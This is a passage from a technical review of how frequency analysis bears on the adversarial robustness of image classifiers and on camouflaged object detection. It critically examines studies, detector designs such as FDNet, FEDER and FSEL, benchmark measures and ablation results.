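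Maiya and colleagues then restricted the attack to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against the ordinary network and low-frequency attacks worked better against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies without reversing the trend. So the idea that adversarial training moves a network's reliance from high to low frequencies seems to come largely from CIFAR-10.

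Image size does not seem to explain the difference between the datasets. A CIFAR-10 photograph fits a whole animal into 32 pixels, so even its larger parts vary quickly from pixel to pixel, but Maiya and colleagues got similar results when they shrank the images of the other two datasets and retrained. Their results also held for VGG-16, an older CNN, and for attacks with an L2 budget. They also deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training, and accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

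They attribute the pattern to the dataset alone, but later work contradicts this. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the spectrum depends on both the dataset and the model's frequency bias. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) took the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the input image and found that the frequencies models were sensitive to varied with the dataset, training method and architecture. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) analysed PGD perturbations and found that an ordinarily trained vision transformer relied less on high frequencies on ImageNet than its counterpart did on CIFAR-10, which is also consistent with the dataset playing a role.

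### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most attacks change pixels directly. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that this makes CNNs look more fragile than transformers. They built an attack that can alter an image's pixels, Fourier amplitudes or phases, and compared models at equal image quality.

Pixel changes were the most effective against two ResNets, while phase changes were the most effective against three transformers, ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. The phase attack distorted mainly high frequencies against ResNet-50 and mainly low frequencies against the transformers. Another transformer, DeiT-S, behaved more like a ResNet. Its developers had trained it to imitate a CNN, and a version without this training was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers.

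Kim and colleagues also limited the phase attack to particular frequency bands. The high-frequency version was the weakest against ViT-B, but against ResNet-50 it was even stronger than the unrestricted attack. The unrestricted attack can make every change that the restricted one can, so its optimisation must have stopped short of the best perturbation. The ResNet-50 result therefore doesn't reflect the network alone.

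Kim and colleagues then combined the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B predicted the class of the phase photograph in 33.9% of cases and the class of the amplitude photograph in 0.3%. ResNet-50 did so in 2.0% and 0.1% of cases, so almost all of its predictions matched neither photograph. The main transformers had trained on more data than the ResNets, but Kim and colleagues report similar trends for models trained on the same dataset.

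In another of their tests, ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy when they cut every amplitude by 90%, and both models were more sensitive to an equal reduction of the phases. This test is less informative because cutting all the amplitudes equally only dims the image, whereas shrinking the phases scrambles its layout.

Self-attention may partly explain why the architectures differ, because averaging over tokens tends to make patches more alike. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that self-attention weakens high frequencies more and more with depth.

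Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, repeated the comparison with four attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They removed the high frequencies from attacked and clean images, then gradually restored them. With only the lowest frequencies present, CNNs classified both kinds of image about equally well. As the higher frequencies returned, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers' accuracy on clean and attacked images already differed by 10 to 20 points at low frequencies.

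Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively protect CNNs, but a peak of 40% is a poor recovery. Maiya and colleagues had already objected to such filtering experiments, because removing low frequencies for comparison also removes much of what identifies the object. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem in another test by filling the removed frequencies with those of the clean image. ResNet-18's accuracy fell gradually as they used more of the attacked image's spectrum, without a sharp drop at any one band.

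The two groups still disagree about CNNs on Tiny ImageNet. Chen and colleagues locate the attack in the middle and high frequencies, while Maiya and colleagues locate it in the low and middle frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* also finds that perturbations on this dataset do most of their damage at low frequencies. The studies use different methods, either filtering attacked images or measuring the network's response to each frequency, but it is unclear whether this explains the whole disagreement.

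### Dependence on the attack

Yin and colleagues warned that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the attacker makes them. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. It uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into an image. The attack changes the latent until the decoded image fools a surrogate classifier, and periodically smooths the change.

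Shaar and colleagues compared the spectra of perturbations on 100 images. Perturbations from the latent attack were concentrated at low frequencies, while those from pixel-space attacks extended further into the middle and high frequencies. The decoder tends to turn small changes in the latent into smooth changes in the image. Many pixel-space attacks instead keep only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which turns gradual changes into abrupt steps. Maiya and colleagues note that this moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. Some of the fine detail in ordinary perturbations therefore comes from the attack algorithm and is little evidence about the network.

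The latent attack was effective, but viewers usually noticed the changes. Eight participants accepted 19.0% of its images as unmodified, compared with 91.5% of clean images. The reported image quality corresponds to a root mean square change of about 20 grey levels, which is more than the nominal limit of 16 for any single pixel value. The attack enforces that limit only through a penalty. Maiya and colleagues do show low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet that they consider imperceptible, but they did not test this with viewers.

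Recent work also found weaknesses across the spectrum in vision-language models, which produce text about images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks under three frequency constraints were all highly effective at a budget of 8/255. However, in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), noise harmed two models more at the frequencies where they were most sensitive to faint patterns than noise of the same size did at other frequencies.

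### Does changing the reliance make a network robust?

If relying on high frequencies makes networks fragile, training them to use lower ones should make them substantially more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this on CNNs in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026). They began with networks that had been trained to match recorded activity in the human visual cortex and that resist attacks better than ordinary CNNs. They estimated each network's reliance on a frequency band from the share of perturbation energy in that band.

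Across these networks and several controls, robustness was strongly associated with frequency. The rank correlation was 0.98 for the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people need to recognise objects, and 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles. It was −0.81 for the highest band, 56 to 112 cycles. (These frequencies do not line up with Maiya and colleagues' low and high halves of the 8×8 DCT. In a 224-pixel image, the coarsest varying pattern of such a block already corresponds to 14 cycles per image, so their "low" half includes much of what Shao and colleagues treat as the middle.)

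Shao and colleagues then changed the reliance directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside a chosen band, so that only this band kept its normal structure. Networks steered towards low frequencies shifted their reliance much further than the brain-matched networks had, but gained little or no robustness. Networks steered towards the 28-to-56 band became less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98, as did networks steered towards both ranges. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency profile is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Their training method may teach a network which frequencies to use without teaching it which features to extract from them, so the results do not rule out every role for frequency.

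The original claim is partly right. Ordinary CNNs, especially on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, use fine detail that people hardly notice, and pixel-space attacks can exploit it. But reliance on high frequencies explains only part of their fragility, probably a small part, because networks also fail under low-frequency attacks and steering them towards low frequencies helps little. A sensitivity map describes a particular model, dataset and kind of perturbation, so it is of limited use to a defender who wants to filter out the dangerous frequencies, or to an attacker who uses a map of one model to place a perturbation or backdoor trigger in another.

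## How do detectors use frequency to find camouflaged objects?

Camouflage makes an object's colours and coarse pattern resemble those of its surroundings, but the match is rarely perfect at every scale. A moth's wings can have the same browns as the bark under them and markings of about the same size, but a smoother texture. Frequency-based detectors rest on the premise that fine texture often differs even where colour and coarse pattern match.

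Two surfaces can have the same mix of brightnesses but differ clearly at high frequencies, like the smooth and jagged rows in the DCT example above. A CNN that receives only pixels can learn to detect this difference, but a frequency branch provides it from the start, which may help when there are only a few thousand training images.

There is little direct evidence for the premise. Zhong, Li and colleagues illustrate it in *Detecting Camouflaged Object in Frequency Domain* with one photograph, in which a patch of a well-hidden object and a patch of background have visibly different DCT coefficients. They also argue that detectors should go beyond human vision because animals perceive more wavebands than people do. But these wavebands are ranges of light wavelengths, such as ultraviolet, that an ordinary RGB photograph does not record. The DCT only rearranges what is already in the photograph,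 so this argument does not support using the DCT.

Photography and processing also affect the cue. A camera focused on an animal blurs the distant background, which creates a difference in high frequencies unrelated to camouflage. Detectors then usually shrink the photograph. If its width goes from 1,248 pixels to 416, the size that Zhong and colleagues use, the finest pattern left repeats every six pixels of the original, so the detector's "high" frequencies are middle frequencies of the original photograph.

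### Datasets and measures

Researchers mostly train and test on four collections of photographs with hand-drawn masks.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| CHAMELEON | none | 76 |
| CAMO | 1,000 | 250 |
| COD10K | 3,040 | 2,026 |
| NC4K | none | 4,121 |

Researchers usually train one model on the 4,040 training images of CAMO and COD10K combined and test it on each test set separately. Results on CHAMELEON and NC4K therefore show how well a detector works on collections it was not trained on. Because CHAMELEON is small, each image accounts for 1.3% of the average, and a few difficult images can change the ranking of two detectors.

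The simplest measure is the mean absolute error,

M = (1/N) · Σ |Pᵢ − Gᵢ|, summed over all N pixels,

where Pᵢ is the predicted likelihood, between 0 and 1, that pixel i belongs to the object, and Gᵢ is 1 inside the true mask and 0 outside. Lower is better. Camouflaged objects are often small, and this makes the error look good even for useless predictions. If the object covers 5% of the image, an empty mask has an error of only 0.05. So does a mask that covers the whole object plus a patch of background of the same size.

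The F-measure distinguishes these two cases. It combines precision, the share of the marked area that belongs to the object, with recall, the share of the object that the mask covers. The empty mask has a recall of 0 and scores 0. The mask that is twice as large as the object has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so it scores 0.67 if both count equally. The weighted F-measure also depends on where the errors are. A false mark far from the object lowers the score more than one at its edge, and a missed pixel lowers it less if the prediction has marked its neighbours correctly.

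The structure-measure scores the overall form of the prediction, usually as the average of two parts. The first compares the prediction with the true mask in each of four rectangles that meet at the object's centre. The second is higher when the predicted values are high and even inside the object and low and even outside it. Most papers also report the E-measure, which compares the two masks pixel by pixel after subtracting each mask's average. Higher is better for all of these except the mean absolute error.

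Some papers report an adaptive F-measure instead of the weighted one. The adaptive measure first turns the prediction into a black-and-white mask, using a threshold that depends on the prediction's average value, and it ignores the position of errors. It tends to give higher scores, so the two measures are not interchangeable, but *CamoNAS* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier detector's adaptive scores in a column of weighted ones.

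### A DCT branch beside the pixels

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues published a detector that later papers call FDNet. To their knowledge, it was the first to use frequency information for camouflaged object detection. It runs a DCT branch alongside an ordinary CNN that processes the pixels.

The DCT branch starts with the same fixed calculation as Xu and colleagues' classifier. It converts the image to JPEG's colour channels (YCbCr), applies the 8×8 DCT, and gathers each frequency into its own channel. This turns a 416×416 image into a 52×52 grid with 192 channels.

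FDNet next adjusts these coefficients with self-attention, partly because JPEG compression may have damaged them. It shrinks the grid to k×k positions and splits the 192 channels into a low-frequency half and a high-frequency half. In the first three attention layers, each frequency channel is a token, described by its strengths at the k² positions. One layer processes the low half, another processes the high half, and the third relates all 192 frequencies to one another. A final layer treats each position as a token to relate different parts of the image, which the DCT cannot do because it handles each block separately. Attention may be able to estimate a damaged coefficient from intact ones, but it cannot recover detail that compression has erased.

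A filter then multiplies each channel by a weight:

X = x ⊙ (f_base + σ(f)), with σ(y) = (1 − e⁻ʸ)/(1 + e⁻ʸ).

Here x holds the adjusted coefficients, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the network learns f. σ keeps the learned part between −1 and 1. The fixed part, f_base, is 1 for high bands and 0 for low ones, so high bands can have weights between 0 and 2, and low bands between −1 and 1. If f starts at zero, the filter at first passes only the high bands. Zhong and colleagues count a band as high if its number in JPEG's zigzag order, which runs from 0 to 63, is above 16.

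They also trained a version without f_base, and its learned weights still favoured the high bands, whereas Xu and colleagues' gates mostly kept low frequencies. These results could both be right, because recognising an object mostly depends on its overall shape, while finding a camouflaged object depends on any remaining difference from its background. But the weights are weak evidence. The attention layers have already mixed the channels, so a large weight on one channel no longer corresponds to a single DCT frequency. High-frequency coefficients also tend to be small, and larger weights may partly compensate for that.

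FDNet combines the two branches at four stages of the CNN. At each stage it resizes the frequency features to match the CNN's feature map and calculates two matrices, T₁ and T₂, from both together. The fused features are

X_fused = (T₁ · X_pixel) ⊗ v₁ + (T₂ · X_frequency) ⊗ v₂.

Each matrix has a row and a column for every position, so multiplying by it replaces each position's feature with a weighted sum of the features at all positions. This lets the network correct for the different areas that the two kinds of feature cover. The vectors v₁ and v₂ adjust the strength of each channel. A further attention module compares positions and then channels. It is meant to separate the camouflaged object from ordinary objects that also differ from the background.

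### What the DCT loss rewards

FDNet's training combines standard pixel losses with a loss on DCT coefficients:

L = ‖DCT(x ⊗ Y) − DCT(x ⊗ M)‖² / q.

In this formula, x is the image, Y the predicted mask, M the true mask, ⊗ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and q the JPEG quantisation table. The loss cuts the object out of the image twice, once with each mask, and compares the DCTs of the two cut-outs.

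The DCT is linear, so the difference inside the bars equals DCT(x ⊗ (Y − M)), the transform of the parts of the image where the masks disagree. Without q, the loss would reduce, by Parseval's theorem, to a squared pixel error in which bright pixels count more than dark ones. As the formula stands, a mistake on a completely black pixel adds nothing to the loss. Dividing by the steps in table q makes high-frequency errors count least, because those steps are largest at high frequencies. With the de facto brightness table, a squared error at the highest frequency counts about a sixth as much as one at zero frequency.

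Because the loss favours low frequencies, it penalises a missed object more than a rough outline. Suppose an object covers the last two pixels in a row of four. If the predicted mask extends one pixel too far, 68% of the error's energy falls in the upper two of the four DCT coefficients. If the prediction misses the object entirely, only 6% does. Zhong and colleagues also expect the loss to help mainly with locating the object. FDNet favours high frequencies in its input and low frequencies in its loss. These choices are compatible because fine texture can reveal an object whose mask is a large smooth shape.

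### Learnable wavelets and edge reconstruction

The year after FDNet, He, Li and colleagues presented FEDER in *Camouflaged Object Detection with Feature Decomposition and Edge Reconstruction*. FEDER splits the CNN's feature maps, rather than the image, into frequency bands. They distinguish two problems. An object's colours and patterns can resemble the background so closely that a detector cannot locate it, and its boundary can be so ambiguous that a detector locates it but draws the wrong outline. FEDER uses wavelets mainly for the first problem and a separate edge task for the second.

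FEDER passes each feature map through a low-frequency filter and a high-frequency filter. Both start as Haar filters, and training adjusts their weights. He et al. associate the low band with colour and illumination, and the high band with texture and edges. They expect both bands to contain useful cues.

Frequency in a feature map is different from frequency in the image. FEDER decomposes four feature maps, whose widths range from 1/4 to 1/32 of the image's width. In the coarsest map, neighbouring values are 32 image pixels apart, so the finest pattern it can hold repeats every 64 pixels. A high frequency in that map means the network's response changes from one region to the next, though the texture that caused the response may be much finer.

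FEDER then applies a different attention module to each band. The high band goes through a small convolutional block that preserves texture, then through attention that strengthens particular positions and channels. For the low band, FEDER first normalises the features within each channel and across the channels at each position. This removes overall differences in strength, which He and colleagues regard as largely redundant, and makes regions with unusual colour or lighting stand out more.

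FEDER also combines maps of different sizes. Coarse maps identify the object's region more reliably, while fine maps hold more spatial detail. FEDER shrinks the fine map and, in each small window, finds the slope σ and offset μ that make σ · (fine map) + μ best fit the coarse map, giving more weight to positions with high attention. It then enlarges σ and μ and applies them to the full-size fine map, which aligns the detail with the coarse map without the blurring that simple enlargement would cause. The decoder, which produces the mask, takes in the combined high bands at its finest level and the combined low bands at its coarsest.

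For the boundary problem, FEDER learns to predict an edge map alongside the mask. Its edge module uses a numerical method for differential equations. An ordinary residual layer computes e + F(e), where F is a small network, which has the same form as one step of Euler's method. FEDER instead computes

e_next = e + g · F₁ + (1 − g) · F₂, with F₁ = F(e) and F₂ = F(e + F₁),

where g is a learned weight. This is a second-order Runge–Kutta step when g is ½. For a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size, the exact value after one unit of time is 2.718. One Euler step gives 2 and one second-order step gives 2.5.

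He and colleagues argue that this greater accuracy suits the fine detail of edges. This is only an analogy, because no known differential equation describes the correct edge features, so there is no exact solution to approximate. The module may simply benefit from applying F twice. The edge task has a clearer purpose, since it penalises vague outlines directly. Its loss measures the overlap between the predicted and true edges, which prevents the many pixels without an edge from dominating. The decoder also multiplies its features by one minus the previous, coarser prediction, so each level concentrates on areas the detector has not yet marked.

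### An invertible wavelet in CamoNAS

The loss He and colleagues give for FEDER has no term that makes the learned filters invertible, so training could produce filters that discard part of the signal. Ren and colleagues add such a term in CamoNAS. Its wavelet applies two short filters, one low-pass and one high-pass, along both rows and columns. This gives four sub-bands, as with the Haar wavelet, and training adjusts the filters along with the rest of the network.

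Two equations describe when a second pair of filters can restore the original signal:

A₀(z)S₀(z) + A₁(z)S₁(z) = 2

A₀(−z)S₀(z) + A₁(−z)S₁(z) = 0

A₀ and A₁ are polynomials whose coefficients are the weights of the low and high filters, and S₀ and S₁ are the polynomials of the restoring filters. Replacing z with −z flips the sign of every second weight. The first equation ensures that the signal comes back at full strength, and the second ensures that the aliasing caused by keeping only every second value cancels out. Haar filters satisfy both exactly. CamoNAS penalises departures from the equations, so its learned wavelet is only approximately invertible. The penalty ensures that the four sub-bands together retain the image, but it does not affect whether they separate object from background.

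Unlike FEDER, CamoNAS applies the wavelet transform to the image. One network processes the sub-bands and another processes the RGB pixels. A small module merges their features only at the end and produces the mask. For future work, Ren and colleagues suggest letting the two networks interact earlier.

They also leave much of the network's structure to an automatic search. For each small building block, the search chooses among operations such as convolutions, pooling, an edge filter, a Haar split and a Gaussian blur. For each layer, it chooses whether to halve, keep or double the resolution, within a range from a quarter to a thirty-second of the image's width. During the search, the network computes a weighted mixture of all the options, and training adjusts the weights. The search then keeps the strongest options, and the resulting network is trained from scratch. The search took four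 GPU-days on two ordinary graphics cards. The data therefore influence where the network uses fine resolution, but the researchers made the decision to have a separate frequency network.

### Fourier features and attention

Each Fourier coefficient of a feature map depends on every position in the map, so the Fourier transform is attractive for comparing an object with its whole surroundings. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency-Spatial Entanglement Learning for Camouflaged Object Detection*, use it in FSEL. They argue that frequencies taken directly from the image, as in FDNet, contain much background noise, and that designs such as FEDER, which consider only a high and a low band, miss information between the two.

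FSEL extracts feature maps with a standard backbone, a network already trained on another task, and processes them in two parallel attention paths, one using spatial features and the other using Fourier coefficients. The frequency path computes an attention map from the coefficients, applies it to them, and transforms the result back into spatial features. Because Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, which the usual softmax function cannot handle, FSEL applies softmax to the real and imaginary parts separately and recombines them.

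Sun and colleagues describe this as attention between frequency bands. With the dimensions they give, however, the attention map has one entry for each pair of feature channels, not for each pair of frequencies. Each entry controls how much of one channel FSEL adds to another, and the amount is the same at every frequency. Because the Fourier transform is linear, mixing channels in this way has the same effect before or after the transform. FSEL weights individual frequencies in a simpler path alongside, which computes

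output = |F⁻¹(w · F(f))|,

where F is the Fourier transform, f the feature map, and w a set of weights between 0 and 1 that a small network calculates from the coefficients. This path is an adaptive filter over all frequencies. It resembles the filter layer of GFNet, except that its weights depend on the image.

The "entanglement" in the title refers to repeated exchange between spatial and frequency features. After the attention step, FSEL adds the two sets of features together, processes the sum in both domains, joins the results, and processes them in both domains again. It also applies frequency filtering when it first estimates the object's rough location and when it refines the mask from coarse to fine.

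### Phase for boundaries

Most of these designs adjust the strength of frequencies. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Boundary-Aware Spatial-Frequency Fusion for Camouflaged Object Detection* that this neglects phase, which carries more of an image's structure. When they rebuild camouflaged images from phase alone, the outlines stand out.

Part of this effect comes from the amplitudes. An image rebuilt from phase alone still needs amplitudes, which are usually all set equal. High frequencies are much weaker than low ones in photographs, so equal amplitudes greatly strengthen the high frequencies and therefore the edges. The phases determine where the edges lie for every leaf and twig as well as for the animal, so a detector still has to learn which outlines belong to the object.

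Yu and colleagues' detector, BASFNet, has one branch for boundaries and one for the object's interior. The boundary branch takes the Fourier transform of a feature map and separates amplitude A from phase P. It first adjusts the amplitude to A′ with a convolution and an attention module. It then calculates weights W from the change in amplitude, multiplies the phase by them, and refines the result:

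P′ = R(P · W(A′ − A)),

where R is a small refinement network. The inverse transform of A′ and P′, added to the original feature map, is the output. So the phase gets a different weight wherever the network has decided to strengthen or weaken a frequency.

Multiplying a phase by a weight is questionable because phase is an angle. Phases of 180° and −180° describe the same wave, but halving them gives 90° and −90°, which are half a cycle apart. Kim and colleagues' experiment, described above, also showed that shrinking phases scrambles an image's layout. BASFNet can learn to limit such damage, and adding the original feature map back preserves the layout, but it is unclear what the adjusted phases represent.

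It is easier to justify how the boundary branch is trained. Yu and colleagues extract a thin outline from each true mask, widen it, and train the branch to predict the result. With a one-pixel outline, a prediction one pixel off does not overlap the correct answer at all. A wider outline allows for small shifts and includes the transition between object and background. They tried widening with squares of up to 9×9 pixels and chose 5×5. A third module then merges the boundary features with the features of the object's interior.

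### Large pre-trained models and video

Some recent detectors add frequency processing to a large vision model without retraining it. *Frequency-Guided Spatial Adaptation for Camouflaged Object Detection* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents FGSA-Net, which keeps a pre-trained vision transformer frozen and trains only small added modules, called adapters, with about 7% as many parameters. An adapter reduces its features to a single map, takes the Fourier transform, and divides the amplitudes into rings around zero frequency. It calculates a weight for each ring, leaves the phases unchanged, and transforms back. The resulting map strengthens the features at some positions more than at others. Each ring contains waves of about the same fineness in all directions, so the weights can favour fine patterns over coarse ones, but not vertical over horizontal.

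In video, phase can be used more directly to track movement, which often reveals an animal that is almost invisible when still. Shifting a whole image changes only its phases. If the image moves by Δx and Δy pixels, the phase of wave (u, v) changes by −2π(uΔx/M + vΔy/N), where M and N are the image's width and height. For example, moving a 64-pixel-wide image two pixels to the right shifts a wave with eight cycles across its width by a quarter of a cycle. *Mamba-based Spatio-Frequency Motion Perception for Video Camouflaged Object Detection* (Li, Fu and Zhao, 2025) presents Vcamba, which follows phase from frame to frame and combines it with spatial features. The formula is exact only when the whole picture moves and wraps around at the edge. If only the animal moves, its phase changes mix with the constant contribution of the background, and the amplitudes change too.

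### Where the assumptions conflict

| Detector | Transform | Applied to | Assumed location of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDNet | DCT | Image | Mainly high bands |
| FEDER | Learnable wavelet | Feature maps | Low and high bands |
| CamoNAS | Learnable wavelet | Image | Coarse band and three detail bands |
| FSEL | Fourier | Feature maps | All frequencies |
| BASFNet | Fourier | Feature maps | Phase, for boundaries |
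| FGSA-Net | Fourier | Feature maps | Amplitude |
| Vcamba | Fourier | Feature maps of video frames | Low and high bands; phase, for motion |

FDNet and FEDER treat low frequencies differently. FDNet's filter suppresses them at first, although training can restore some of them, while FEDER has a separate module to find cues in them. How useful low frequencies are depends partly on how well the camouflage matches the background. An animal that is slightly too dark differs from its background at low frequencies, while one with the right colour but the wrong texture differs at high frequencies. A dataset with thousands of species and settings probably contains both. The two methods are also only loosely comparable because FDNet's bands describe texture within 8×8 blocks, while FEDER's describe changes across a feature map.

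FSEL's criticism that two-band designs miss the frequencies in between is only partly convincing. A wavelet that splits a signal into a low and a high band leaves no gap, since the two bands together can restore the whole signal. However, a detector with two bands cannot strengthen a narrow range in the middle without also strengthening the frequencies around it. Repeating the split at several scales, as FEDER in effect does, reduces this problem.

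Researchers also disagree on whether to transform the image or the features. Sun and colleagues prefer features because the backbone has already suppressed some of the background. But backbones usually learn to classify ordinary photographs first, and they may discard the faint texture that distinguishes a camouflaged object. CamoNAS transforms the image, which avoids this risk but passes on more background detail.

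Papers disagree most sharply about whether amplitude or phase matters more. The FGSA-Net paper cites earlier work as proof that amplitude contains the more critical information about an object, while the BASFNet paper cites other work for the opposite view. Both claims may hold for different parts of the task, since amplitudes could help a detector tell two materials apart and phases could help it trace the object's outline. However, each coefficient of a whole feature map mixes object and background, so neither its amplitude nor its phase describes the object alone. Block DCTs and wavelets have an advantage for comparing the textures of object and background because they keep different locations separate.

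High benchmark scores cannot settle these questions, because these detectors all use ordinary spatial features too, and training can reduce the influence of a frequency path that does not help. A more direct test would compare the spectra of objects and their immediate surroundings in each frequency band across a whole dataset, after accounting for focus and compression.

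## How much of the improvement in camouflaged object detection comes from frequency?

Frequency-based detectors outscored their predecessors, but most also had extra layers, and some had extra training losses or stronger backbones. Frequency itself probably contributes little, about 0.01 or 0.02 on the weighted F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1. The main evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers add or remove one part of a model, retrain it and compare the scores. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are weighted F-measures on the COD10K test set.

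### FDNet step by step

Zhong and colleagues started with a U-Net, a standard segmentation network that shrinks an image to analyse it and then enlarges the result into a mask. They used Res2Net, a variant of ResNet, as its backbone, then added the parts of FDNet in turn.

| Version | Weighted F | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, pixels only | 0.680 | |
| Baseline with relation module, pixels only | 0.690 | 0.010 |
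| Baseline with raw DCT input | 0.685 | 0.005 |
| Learned enhancement and frequency loss added | 0.721 | 0.041 |
| Feature alignment added | 0.727 | 0.047 |
| Relation module added (full FDNet) | 0.731 | 0.051 |

The raw DCT input accounts for 0.005 of the 0.051 total gain, or about a tenth. On CAMO it raised the weighted F-measure by only 0.001 and slightly lowered the E-measure. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that adding frequency signals without further processing has limited benefit.

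About 70% of the gain comes from one step that adds both the attention layers in the DCT branch and the loss on DCT coefficients, so the table can't separate their effects. The table also has no version in which the same attention layers receive pixels instead of DCT coefficients, so the layers might have helped with any input. The relation module, an attention module that compares positions and then channels, provides some evidence for this. It added 0.010 to the pixel-only baseline, twice as much as the raw DCT input did, but only 0.004 to the network that already had the other parts. The gains from attention over frequencies and attention over pixels therefore seem to partly overlap.

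However, frequency could contribute more than 0.005, because the network may need the attention layers to use the coefficients. A better upper limit is 0.041, the difference between the full model and the pixel-only network with the relation module. This difference includes whatever the extra layers and the loss would have added without frequency.

The baseline was also strong for its time. The Res2Net baseline in the table above scored 0.680, the same as SINet-V2, a specialised detector. In a separate comparison, a plain U-Net scored 0.655, while three specialised pixel-based detectors scored 0.660, 0.663 and 0.667. On CAMO, the U-Net had the best weighted F-measure of the four. If specialised designs had gained so little over a plain network, a new detector could beat them with general improvements unrelated to camouflage, such as a different backbone. FDNet scored 0.711 with ResNet-50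 and 0.731 with Res2Net, a difference four times as large as the gain from raw DCT input.

### Ablations that add whole modules

The ablations of the later detectors have similar problems. This table shows the comparison in each that comes closest to isolating frequency.

| Detector | Without frequency part | With it | Backbone | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDER | 0.697 | 0.740 | ResNet-50 in both | Attention and merging modules added |
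| BASFNet | 0.759 | 0.776 | Swin in both | Extra branch trained on outlines |
| CamoNAS | 0.552 | 0.798 | Searched network | Second network added |
| FSEL | 0.679 | 0.695 | ResNet-50 in both | Frequency block replaces spatial block |

FEDER's scores are adaptive F-measures, not weighted ones. Each of these comparisons uses the same backbone throughout, except CamoNAS's, where the frequency version has a second searched network. In FEDER, BASFNet and CamoNAS, adding frequency also adds parameters, and FSEL's two blocks may differ in size. None of the ablation tables gives parameter counts or the spread of scores over repeated training runs.

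In FEDER, He and colleagues removed the wavelet decomposition together with the attention modules for its two bands and the module that merges maps of different sizes. The merging module is not specific to frequency, and replacing it with simple enlargement lowered performance by 0.020 on its own. Replacing the learned wavelet with a fixed one lowered it by 0.009. A version that kept the attention and merging modules but gave them features not split into frequency bands would have been more informative. The attention module for low frequencies contributed slightly more than the one for high frequencies (0.016 against 0.012), which doesn't fit well with the idea that fine texture is the main cue.

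FEDER's edge module, which uses no frequency transform, added 0.026. Most of this came from its second-order numerical step, since an ordinary residual block in its place scored 0.722, which is 0.018 lower. This step applies the same small network twice, with the same weights, so a little more computation seems to account for the difference. Frequency adds no more than that in some of the other ablations.

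When Yu and colleagues added BASFNet's phase-based module to a network that already had its spatial and fusion modules, the score rose by 0.017. But the module also learns to predict object outlines. Changing only the width of the training outlines moved the full model's score between 0.771 and 0.790, so the outline training could account for much of the gain. The stripped-down baseline in the same ablation scored only 0.310, less than half the score of FDNet's plain U-Net. Almost any working decoder would improve on that, so gains over this baseline are weak evidence that frequency helps.

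CamoNAS appears to gain the most from frequency. Ren and colleagues report a score of 0.552 with RGB pixels alone, 0.641 with a second, frequency-based network, 0.726 with a learnable wavelet and 0.798 with the penalty that keeps the wavelet nearly invertible. They used the same code, schedule and image augmentation throughout. But the pixel-only version scores at least 0.10 below the plain U-Nets of 2022, so much of the gain may only make up for a weak starting point. Ren and colleagues attribute most of CamoNAS's improvement to the automatic search for paths between resolutions. When they chose the paths greedily instead, the score fell to 0.625. Adding a Haar split to the operations available to the search raised the score by 0.024, and adding a Gaussian blur raised it by another 0.022.

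### Replacing frequency with something else

FSEL provides the fairest comparison because Sun and colleagues tested a spatial and a frequency version of the same block. The network's weighted F-measure was 0.610 without the block, 0.679 with the spatial version, 0.695 with the frequency version, and 0.702 with the complete block, which has both. So the spatial version alone achieves three quarters of the gain. The frequency version also does better than the spatial one on mean absolute error (0.034 against 0.037), but slightly worse on structure-measure (0.812 against 0.816). The same pattern appears on CAMO.

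Differences this small may partly be noise. The complete block has two spatial parts and two frequency parts, and Sun and colleagues also tried leaving out one part at a time. All four of these versions scored between 0.686 and 0.692, below the version with only the two frequency parts. Either the parts interfere with each other unless all are present, or scores vary by about 0.01 between training runs.

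*FCL-COD* (2026), which trains a detector on weaker labels than complete masks, reports an even smaller difference. The detector's E-measure was 0.967 with only the frequency stage, 0.966 with only the spatial stage and 0.969 with both.

*Explicit Visual Prompting for Low-Level Structure Segmentations* (2023) includes a control that the other papers lack. Its method, EVP, adapts a pre-trained model by giving it additional features, called prompts, computed from the image's high frequencies. The control replaces the high frequencies with the original image, a blurred image, a noise-filtered image or an image of zeros. Even the image of zeros improved the results. It contains no information about the object, so this improvement must come from the trainable layers, which can still learn a constant adjustment. High frequencies gave the most consistent improvement across several segmentation tasks,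 which suggests that they help beyond the effect of the trainable layers.

### Comparisons on the same backbone

If frequency were essential, the best frequency-based detectors should beat pixel-only ones with the same backbone. *ZoomNeXt* (2023) presents a strong pixel-only detector. Like its predecessor, ZoomNet, it processes each image at several sizes, in this case 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the normal input size, and combines the results.

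| Detector | Frequency | Backbone | Weighted F |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDNet | Yes | ResNet-50 | 0.711 |
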